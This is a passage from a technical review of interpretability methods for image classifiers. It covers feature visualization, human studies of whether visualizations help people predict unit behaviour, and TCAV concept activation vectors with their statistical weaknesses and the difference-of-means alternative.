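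A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but a viewer can't tell whether a detail comes from the unit or from the generative model. Olah and colleagues placed all these methods on a spectrum from unconstrained search, which finds patterns that never occur in practice, to a search through existing photographs, where misleading coincidences are common.

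### Several images for one unit

A single optimised image can give the wrong idea of a unit even if everything in it is accurate. The image for one unit in the layer mixed4a seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once to activate the unit and to differ from each other. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur.

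To measure how different two images are, the program calculates a table for each of them. For units i and j in a layer, the table contains:

```
G(i,j) = sum over all positions of (activation of i) × (activation of j)
```

The table records which units are active together, regardless of where in the image this happens. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between the images' tables, summed over all pairs of images. The program maximises this term along with the activation. Pushing the images to differ sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes.

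The diverse images for one unit in mixed5a showed several kinds of ball, while those for a unit in mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues concluded in 2017 that single units "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network, an early written warning about polysemantic units. They also visualised combinations of units. Adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit, for example, gave a black and white mosaic. However, they admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

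Shan Carter and colleagues introduced the activation atlas in 2019. It uses combinations of activations that photographs produce, so researchers don't have to choose which combinations to visualise. Carter's team ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, kept the activations at one random position in each, and arranged them on a flat map with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made an optimised image for each average. The atlas gives an overview of a layer, but each image represents an average, which may not match any single photograph.

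### Deeper networks

The 2017 method works much less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make images for the classes of a vision transformer and compared these with ImageNet photographs. The optimised images had far more of their energy in high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail, than the photographs did. The paper's method, MACO, prevents this by fixing the strength of every spatial frequency.

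Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases:

```
image = inverse Fourier transform of  r · exp(iφ)

r = average magnitudes in photographs (fixed)
φ = phases (optimised)
```

Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, while the 2017 method used ten in the comparison. MACO also shows which parts of the image the optimisation changed most, and can make the rest transparent.

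To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues tested whether six other networks recognised the category in the images each method produced. For images made from a large ResNet, MobileNet recognised 93% of those from MACO and 36% of those from the 2017 method. The other five networks also did better with MACO. This shows that the images contain features that different networks associate with the category. However, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge, a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something unnatural, an accurate picture of it may need to look unnatural, and fixed magnitudes could hide it.

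### The claim about causes

Looking at the photographs that activate a unit most is easier than making optimised images, but Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what tends to appear alongside the cause. Most photographs of dogs' eyes also show dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a unit detects. An optimised image starts as noise, so whatever appears in it should be there because it activates the unit.

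This is only partly true of the images people look at, because the constraints also shape them. The diversity term, for example, sometimes adds eyes. Fel and colleagues also measured how much the constraints reduced activation. MACO reached a category score of about 5 with its random crops and noise and nearly 12 without them, but the images made without them looked less like photographs. An optimised image is therefore a compromise between what the unit responds to most and what a person can recognise.

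Even an image that perfectly maximises a unit's activation might reveal little about how the unit usually behaves. Optimised images often produce much higher activations than any photograph does. A unit might also respond fairly strongly to something that its optimised image doesn't show. Network dissection has a similar problem because it uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, but those activations at least come from photographs.

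Higher activation does not reliably make an image clearer, either. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports on images optimised for a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain area that responds to faces, the image with the clearest face did not have the highest predicted response. The paper therefore recommends running the optimisation several times and choosing an image by eye. Choosing by eye is reasonable for illustration, but it lets the researcher's expectations influence which image counts as typical.

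### Predicting which photograph a unit prefers

For several years, the main evidence for feature visualization was that the images looked meaningful. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the images help people predict what a unit will do. Participants saw reference images for a unit in InceptionV1, some of which activated it strongly and some weakly. These were either optimised images or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more.

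In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. A second experiment, with 23 participants, confirmed the advantage of photographs. People who already knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who did not. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph.

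Critics often suspect that published visualizations show only the most interpretable units. Borowski and colleagues therefore compared units selected as easy to interpret with randomly chosen ones. Participants did slightly better on the selected units, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment shows that optimised images carry information about units. The comparison with photographs is less conclusive, because the task favoured photographs in two ways. Participants had to choose between two images that were also photographs, and these came from the extremes of the unit's activation range, as the reference photographs did. A participant could succeed by matching similar-looking pictures without knowing what in them activated the unit. If a unit detects dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it detects dogs' faces will usually still choose the right photograph.

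### Predicting the effect of covering something up

After reviewers and audiences commented on that experiment, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task that tests causal understanding more directly (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a square in a different place on each. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy would activate the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit detects eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

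Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five conditions. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, and people who saw optimised images 67%. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important part. They scored between 66% and 67%. People did significantly better with any of the four kinds of reference image than without them, but the differences between the four kinds were not significant. Two of the researchers did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

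Participants who saw no reference images scored 60% by guessing from the photograph alone. Zimmermann and colleagues found that choosing the copy in which the main object was visible gave 63%. Participants who saw optimised images scored about four percentage points higher than this rule. For most units, participants scored close to or just above chance, though they did much better on a few.

The test is limited because a square of fixed size may cover only part of what matters, or cover other things as well. In some trials the two squares had similar effects on the activation, and people tended to do worse on those. Still, if optimised images isolate causes better than photographs do, this task should have suited them particularly well, and the results showed no sign of such an advantage.

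Fel and colleagues used a similar task to test MACO, with 174 participants and three networks. They studied output units, each of which stands for a category such as "peacock" or "broccoli". The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high with the partly transparent MACO images as with images from the 2017 method, and about 1.9 times as high with the full MACO images. The 2017 images were not significantly better than no images. More realistic optimised images can therefore help people more, at least for units with a known category. But the experiment had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

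### Newer and larger networks

Olah and colleagues refined their method on InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more units and might not need to store several features in each. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine networks that ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million images.

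More than 1,900 people did the task from Borowski's experiment for 767 randomly chosen units. With photographs as reference images, they were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder. The researchers made no optimised images for the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method. For all the other networks, photographs helped more than optimised images. The gap was smaller for a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples, probably because its gradients produce less noise.

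Part of the difference in the results for optimised images may come from the method's settings, which researchers had tuned for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network, but not all of them. The settings can't explain the results with photographs, which don't need them.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by having participants compare photographs from around the top and bottom 1% of activations, instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy fell sharply when participants used reference photographs and almost to chance when they used optimised images. A photograph in the top 1% still activates a unit far more than most photographs do. People who could recognise the photographs that activated a unit most therefore knew little about its other strong responses, which is evidence that an extreme stimulus can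 be a poor guide to a unit's ordinary behaviour.

### Measuring interpretability without people

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Their score uses the same task. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the new photographs with strong and weak activations, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the corresponding sets of reference images. If s is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the estimated probability of a correct choice is:

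```
p = σ( α · [ (s(q⁺,E⁺) - s(q⁺,E⁻)) - (s(q⁻,E⁺) - s(q⁻,E⁻)) ] )
```

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability is high if the strongly activating photograph looks more like the strong references, and the weakly activating one more like the weak references. The unit's score is the average over 20 such tasks. Zimmermann and colleagues set α, the only free parameter, using 5% of the units for which they had human results.

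The score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy across all the units that people had judged. Given the noise in the human results, the highest expected correlation was about 0.82. The researchers also tested the score on units that nobody had judged. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in two networks, and 236 new participants did much better on the high-scoring units. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers made the prediction before they collected the answers.

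They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as the reference images. GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider layers tended to score higher, which fits the idea that units in narrow layers have to share features, though other differences between layers could also explain it.

The score measures whether the images at the extremes of a unit's range look consistent to people, not whether the unit is useful or sophisticated. Even a ResNet with random weights scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. During training, the network's score peaked after the first pass through the data and then fell as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and shapes, and later replaces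 them with features that are harder for people to recognise.

### What a maximum can tell us

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) approached the same problem mathematically in *Don't trust your eyes*. Suppose we know which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If they are 0 and 1, we can guess 0.5 for any other image and be wrong by at most 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a smaller error without more knowledge of the unit.

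For example, suppose a unit's activation depends only on brightness, never falls as brightness rises, and is 0 for black and 1 for white. One such unit might stay near 0 until the image is almost white, while another might jump close to 1 as soon as the image is slightly brighter than black. A medium grey gives almost 0 in the first unit and almost 1 in the second, so we can't tell from the extremes alone even whether the activation for grey is closer to 0 or 1.

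The proof covers neural networks in general, including trained ones, and several simpler kinds of function. Prediction becomes possible only under strong assumptions, for example if the function is a straight line with a single input. The theorem therefore rules out treating an optimised image as sufficient evidence of what a unit does. However, it concerns guarantees about the worst error over all possible inputs, most of which look like noise, so it does not show that visualizations are useless for real units and ordinary photographs. The participants who scored 82% had evidently learned something from them.

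Geirhos and colleagues also compared how InceptionV1 processes optimised images and photographs. They made an optimised image for each category and measured how closely its activations in every layer correlated with those for photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different categories, such as a cat and a pizza. The optimised images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

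Optimised images have unusual colours and textures, so the early layers should respond to them differently. The rise in similarity towards the end is also expected, because the optimisation targeted a unit in the last layer. The low similarity in the middle layers is more troubling, because researchers had described the units there as detecting parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain some of the same parts as a real one. The test used only category units, so it doesn't show how well optimised images represent units in the middle of the network.

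Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead, while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same.

### Replies from defenders

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization by itself would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and they checked their reading of the dog-fur unit against photographs. Fel and colleagues attribute the weak results in the experiments with people to the optimised images' lack of realism and to their use in isolation.

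The 2021 experiment had already partly tested the second explanation. One group saw five photographs and four optimised images together, and did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. The first explanation has more support, because people did better with the more realistic MACO images. However, the more a method forces its images to look like photographs, the less sure we can be that everything in them is there because of the unit.

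Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. Studies of curve detectors in InceptionV1 used optimised images in roughly this way, alongside several other kinds of evidence. Other researchers have tested whether synthesised images help people find faults planted in a network, a task closer to practical use than guessing activations.

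### Moving away from the maximum

Some recent methods still optimise an image but no longer aim for the highest activation. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) record how activations in earlier layers are distributed for real images that strongly activate a unit. They then optimise a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages repetition, because an image that repeats the same pattern everywhere would produce too many high activations in some units. They found repetition to be a common fault of MACO images on newer networks.

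Matching real images brings back the problem of coincidental features. If most photographs that activate a "beak" unit also show grass, the optimised image may contain grass. To prevent this, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit. The result then depends on the quality of that estimate as well as on the unit's gradient.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise both optimised images and collections of top photographs. If researchers choose all photographs above some threshold, most of them will usually be only just above it, and a small change to the threshold can replace many of them. They propose to make strongly activating images more likely without a sharp cut-off:

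```
q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z
```

Here p(x) is how likely an image is among natural images, s(x) is the activation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0, the formula gives natural images. As β increases, images with strong activations become more common, but unnatural images remain rare. Zhou and colleagues proved that no other distribution with the same average activation is closer to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

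They produce such images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and use the activation to guide each step. They applied this to features that a relative of the sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a recent vision model. A realistic detail may still come from what the diffusion model learned about images in training rather than from the feature, a difficulty that Olah and colleagues described in 2017.

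The older approach is also used with newer tools. *SALVE* (2025) describes starting from noise and maximising the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature, with a total variation penalty and random transformations much like those used for single units. The optimisation targets a learned direction instead of a unit, but the resulting image still doesn't show how that direction behaves on ordinary photographs.

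## TCAV: measuring how a class score responds to a concept direction

With network dissection and feature visualization, a researcher starts from a unit or direction and looks for what it responds to. People who use a network often start from a concept instead. For example, a doctor may want to know whether a network that grades eye disease relies on a certain kind of aneurysm, and there may be no single unit for it. Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec can learn a direction for a concept, but a direction can match a concept well without affecting any of the network's answers.

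In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) also learned directions from examples, then measured how a class score responds to them. They called such a direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and the method Testing with CAVs (TCAV).

### From example images to a direction

The analyst defines a concept by collecting images of it, such as photographs of striped objects for stripes, and a second set of random photographs. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's categories. In one experiment, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

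The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. Kim and colleagues flatten these activations into a single vector, which in mixed3b has 28 × 28 × 480 = 376,320 numbers per image. A unit can therefore have different weights at the top and bottom of the image.

The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier computes v · a + b, where a is an image's vector of activations, and assigns the image to the concept if the result is positive. The vector v is perpendicular to the flat boundary where the result is zero. The CAV is v scaled to length 1.

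The classifier's accuracy on held-out images shows how easily the concept can be read from the layer. In the networks that Kim and colleagues studied, accuracy for colours was high throughout, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers. But a network may not use everything that a classifier can read from it. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) examines two networks that mark spoken English tests. A classifier's accuracy in recovering an attribute, such as the speaker's first language, did not reliably indicate how much that attribute influenced the mark.

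### From a direction to a score

To measure influence, TCAV uses the part of the network after the chosen layer. Let h(a) be the score of a class, such as "zebra", before the network converts scores into probabilities. For an image x with activations a, the sensitivity to the concept is the rate at which h changes as the activations move along v:

```
S(x)  =  limit, as ε -> 0, of  [ h(a + εv) - h(a) ] / ε
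      =  (gradient of h at a) · v

TCAV score  =  images of the class with S(x) > 0
               ---------------------------------
                    all images of the class
```

Suppose a layer has two activations, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and the class has four images:

| Image | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| C | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 |
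| D | (−5, 1) | −3.0 + 0.8 = −2.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The average of all four is only 0.015, because the large negative value for image D nearly cancels the three positive ones. A TCAV score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the concept raises the class score by much, or even that its average effect is positive.

Kim and colleagues mention using the size of the sensitivities instead. Labroo and colleagues use the angle between the gradient and the CAV, averaged over speakers. This distinguishes a gradient that points along the CAV from one almost perpendicular to it, but it ignores the gradient's length. In the example, the average cosine is about 0.31, which again suggests a positive effect. This is partly because image C's tiny gradient counts as much as image D's large one.

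The score is even less informative in the last module of InceptionV1. After that module, the network only averages each map and applies a final set of weights, so the gradient is the same for every image. All the sensitivities therefore have the same sign, so the TCAV score for a single CAV must be 0 or 1. A value in between can only come from averaging the scores of several CAVs.

The derivative also gives the effect of a very small step. A larger step might switch later ReLUs on or off and have a different effect, and the shifted activations might not correspond to any real image.

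### Repeating the test with new random images

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues keep the concept images and repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times. If the concept has no consistent effect, the scores should average about 0.5. They test this with a two-sided t-test:

```
t  =  (average score - 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)
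```

Kim et al. also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. In InceptionV1's layer mixed4a, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras.

With 500 runs, however, the test can detect effects too small to matter. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, t is about 4.5, which is highly significant, although 0.52 is hardly different from 0.5. The test also can't show whether a different set of striped photographs would give the same result, because the concept images are the same in every run.

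### Comparing related concepts

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs, because both directions separate pictures of hair from random photographs. To find what distinguishes them, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on one concept against the other and call the result a relative CAV. When the concepts are striped, dotted and meshed textures, the negative examples for stripes are the dotted and meshed images together.

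A high relative score for stripes means that moving from dots and mesh towards stripes tends to raise the zebra score. This could happen because stripes raise the zebra score or because dots and mesh lower it.

### Results on InceptionV1 and Inception V3

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs matched their intended concepts. They sorted photographs by how closely each image's activations aligned with a CAV. When they sorted images of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which may relate to suits or ties. They also optimised images to activate a CAV, as in feature visualization, and obtained recognisable patterns for knitted textures and two breeds of dog.

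They then applied TCAV to InceptionV1 and InceptionV3, mostly using relative CAVs. Red was important for the fire engine class, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For the "dumbbell" class, the concept "arms" mattered more than the alternatives. This gave quantitative support to a 2015 observation by researchers at Google that an optimised image of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

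Some results pointed to social bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had labels for gender or race. The racial concept had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output, while stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers.

Most of these findings agree with common sense or earlier work, so TCAV's answers are plausible. The findings are weaker evidence that the answers are correct, because nobody knew independently how much either network relied on each concept. Kim and colleagues ran a firmer test by training networks on captioned images and estimating the right answer for each network.

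They also altered a noise image and an ordinary photograph until the network classified both as zebras with almost complete confidence. The altered images' TCAV scores were distributed differently from those of real zebras. The researchers suggested that unusual scores might help detect such attacks, though they did not build a defence.

### Grading eye disease

Kim and colleagues also studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease that threatens sight, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the signs doctors use for diagnosis had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant sign had a low one.

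The network differed from the doctors on grade 1, where a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a fairly high TCAV score. This matched a known error, in that the network often gave grade 2 to patients who should have had grade 1. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for grade 1.

This example is closer to practical use than the zebra example, because TCAV suggested an explanation for a real error. Kim and colleagues did not test the explanation by checking whether reducing the influence of the aneurysms improved the grades.

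### Different pictures of the same concept

The choice of concept images can change the CAV almost completely. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet trained to recognise places and learned CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Both collections are part of Broden, the dataset used for network dissection.

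They measured how well each CAV identified its concept using AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. They then compared the two CAVs for each concept by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

| Concept | Cosine similarity | AUC, Pascal | AUC, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.02 | 83% | 93% |
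| Bag | 0.01 | 75% | 79% |
| Pole | 0.06 | 79% | 89% |
| Box | 0.09 | 80% | 83% |
| Ceiling | 0.27 | 93% | 97% |
| Average of all 32 | 0.087 | 88% | 92% |

The CAVs identified their concepts well, yet the two directions for a concept were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.087. That is only slightly better than chance, since random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not the TCAV scores. Two directions this different could still give the same score for a class, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

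They suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The choice of collection also affected network dissection, which gave very different labels to about half of the 123 units they compared.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept images that resemble the network's training data. To measure how much two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, differ from that data, they retrained the network's last layer on each collection to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for only 75.7% of the ADE20k images and 63.7% of the Pascal images, so an explanation built from either collection will probably miss part of what the network does.

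A concept can also be correlated with other features that go unnoticed. In the data that Labroo and colleagues used, Dutch speakers scored on average 0.82 points higher than other candidates on a scale from 0 to 6. A classifier trained to recognise Dutch speakers may therefore partly recognise good English, and a network that gives higher scores for good English would then appear to favour Dutch speakers. The same concern applies to the link between "female" and "apron" if the photographs of women and men also differed in clothing or setting.

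### What the concept is compared with

The non-concept images matter just as much. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat a CAV as a random quantity whose value depends on which images the analyst happens to draw. Their analysis is simplest for a CAV computed without a classifier, by subtracting the average activations of the non-concept images from those of the concept images. Let μ stand for the true average activations, Σ for their covariance (a table of how much each activation varies and which ones vary together) and n for the number of images. With the subscript c for concept images and r for the others:

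```
average CAV        =  μc - μr
covariance of CAV  =  Σc / nc  +  Σr / nr
```

Adding images reduces the covariance, so the CAV varies less from one draw to the next. It doesn't change the average CAV, which depends on the kind of images the analyst chose. Suppose photographs of striped fabric have average activations of (3, 2). If random photographs average (1, 1), the CAV is (2, 1). If the comparison images show plain fabric and average (3, 0), the CAV is (0, 2). The direction (2, 1) partly reflects the difference between fabric and other things, and adding more random photographs won't remove that part.

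Schnoor and colleagues also predict how accurately a CAV will classify new images. Each image gets the value w · a, where w is the CAV. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the values for the images of one group have this mean and variance:

```
mean      =  m · μ
variance  =  mᵀ Σ m  +  μᵀ C μ  +  trace(C Σ)

m = average CAV          C = covariance of the CAV
μ = average activations  Σ = covariance of the activations
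```

The first term of the variance comes from differences between images, the second from uncertainty about the CAV, and the third from the two combined. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, the overlap between the two curves gives the error rate. These predictions closely matched the results on synthetic data and on a ResNet trained on small photographs. An analyst can therefore use the theory to predict how well a CAV will separate two sets of images, but not to judge whether the non-concept images were a sensible choice. Schnoor and colleagues also showed that someone can manipulate a CAV to raise or lower TCAV scores.

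### How many random images are enough?

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied the common case where an analyst has a fixed number of concept images but can draw as many random images as needed. They proved that, under some technical conditions, the variance of the CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Experiments on images, text, tables and combined image-and-text models were consistent with this result.

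The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, often levelled off as N grew. The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and a sensitivity close to zero can change sign after a tiny change in the CAV. In the earlier example, turning the CAV by about 13 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to roughly (0.4, 0.92), changes the sensitivity of image B from 0.2 to −0.06. The network is the same, but the TCAV score drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

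If an image's sensitivity under the ideal CAV is exactly zero, using more random images makes the error in its estimated sensitivity smaller, but the estimate is still as likely to be positive as negative. If the sensitivity is slightly above or below zero, the estimate's sign eventually becomes stable, though this may take more random images than anyone would use.

Averaging the TCAV score over s separate runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/s, which supports Kim's practice of averaging over many runs. An analyst who has 2,000 random images and wants a stable score should therefore divide them among several runs. Someone who needs the direction itself, for example to remove a bias from a network, should use as many as possible in one run. The average can still be wrong if the concept images or the type of non-concept images were badly chosen.

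### Separating a concept from representing it

The classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates two sets of images. Even with perfect data, this can differ from the direction TCAV needs, which is the one in which the activations move when the concept appears.

Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first activation, and both activations contain the same noise, so that a1 = concept + noise and a2 = noise:

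```
concept   noise     a1   a2     a1 - a2
   0        1        1    1        0
   1        1        2    1        1
   0        3        3    3        0
   1        3        4    3        1
```

The first activation alone can't separate the images, because it can be 2 or 4 with the concept and 3 without it. Subtracting the second activation removes the noise and separates them, so the classifier learns the direction (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first activation, in the direction (1, 0). The second activation has a negative weight only because subtracting it cancels the noise.

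TCAV can give the opposite of the correct result when the classifier's direction differs from the concept's. If the concept direction is (1, 0) and the gradient of a class score is (1, 2) for every image, the concept raises the score, since (1, 2) · (1, 0) = 1. But if the classifier's direction is (1, −1), the measured sensitivity is 1 − 2 = −1 for every image, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1.

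The problem was known before TCAV. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), including Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, used essentially the same example in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They credit Stefan Haufe and colleagues, who described the problem in 2014 for recordings of brain activity. The 2017 paper criticised methods that explain a network by its weights or gradients and did not discuss CAVs, but it clearly warned that the weights of a linear model may mostly reflect what the model has to cancel out.

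Neuroscientists correct for this by multiplying the classifier's weights by the covariance of the measurements and dividing by the variance of the target, as described in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*. In the example, this recovers the right direction:

```
| 1.25  1 |   |  1 |     | 0.25 |
|         | × |    |  =  |      |        (0.25, 0) / 0.25 = (1, 0)
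| 1     1 |   | -1 |     | 0    |
```

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the argument to CAVs and proved that common linear classifiers tilt away from the concept direction to reduce noise. How far they tilt depends on how much of the noise the activations share. If the shared noise in the example has variance s² and each activation also has independent noise of variance σ², the direction with the least noise is (1, −s²/(s² + σ²)). This is (1, −1) with no independent noise and (1, −0.5) when the two variances are equal. It approaches the true direction, (1, 0), when the independent noise is much larger than the shared noise.

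The scale of the activations also matters. If one activation is multiplied by ten, the concept changes it by ten times as much, but a logistic classifier with no penalty on its weights gives it a tenth of its former weight.

This may also help explain the results of Ramaswamy and colleagues, though they did not test it. If two collections of photographs contain different distracting features, classifiers trained on them have to cancel different features, so they can recognise the same concept well along two very different directions.

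### Difference of means

Pahde and colleagues recommend subtracting the average activations of the non-concept images from those of the concept images. In the example, the averages are (3, 2) and (2, 2), and their difference is (1, 0), which is the correct direction. This works because the noise has the same average in both sets. If the concept images also had more noise, the difference would include some of it, so the analyst must still choose the comparison images carefully.

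To test the method, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a concept, for example by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin. The change in activations within each pair gave the true direction. In every convolutional layer of a VGG network and on all three controlled datasets, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the classifier's CAV was. The classifier's CAV was better at separating the images, which it was trained to do.

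They also trained networks on artificial birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the beak or the wings, while the other parts varied at random. The networks had to use that part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. The difference of means gave the greatest possible distance in all three networks, while the classifiers' CAVs did so only in one, a ResNet. However, the distance doesn't show whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a CAV that wrongly showed the part lowering the class score would also do well.

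A more practical test retrained networks to rely less on the timestamp. In the VGG network, retraining with the difference of means reduced the share of the prediction attributed to the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while retraining with the classifiers' CAVs left it between 54% and 60%. In two other networks, the difference of means lowered the share by only two or three percentage points.

The method is also fast. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) computes the vector from the average of all images to the average of the concept images. Schnoor and colleagues point out that when the two sets are the same size, this vector is half the difference of means, so its direction is identical. FastCAV was 46.4 times as fast as training a support vector machine, the usual type of classifier, and led to similar conclusions in TCAV.

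That similarity is hard to reconcile with Pahde's results. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that the classifier's direction and the difference of means are the same under strong assumptions. One is that activations vary equally in all directions within each set, with no shared noise, which the example above violates. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that different methods gave very similar CAVs, possibly because an analyst often has about a hundred images and a hundred thousand activations, which is too little data for a classifier to learn much about shared noise. The classifier's error may therefore be small in some layers and large in others. The difference of means is the better default for TCAV because it takes less compute and was at least as well aligned in Pahde's tests. A classifier is still preferable for deciding whether an image contains the concept.

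*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) removes much of the background from the example images. It uses a segmentation model to outline each concept, then computes the CAV as the difference of means between those regions and regions showing other concepts. The CAV therefore depends on the segmentation model and on which other concepts are in the set.

### Concepts without a single direction

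All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describe a layer in which this fails. Suppose the layer has two activations, and four kinds of animal lie near these points:

| Animal | Activations | Striped |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (1, 1) | yes |
| Tiger | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

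The network can classify all four animals because a straight line can separate any one of them from the other three. But no straight line separates zebras and tigers from lions and cows. The difference of means doesn't give a direction either, because both groups average to (0, 0).

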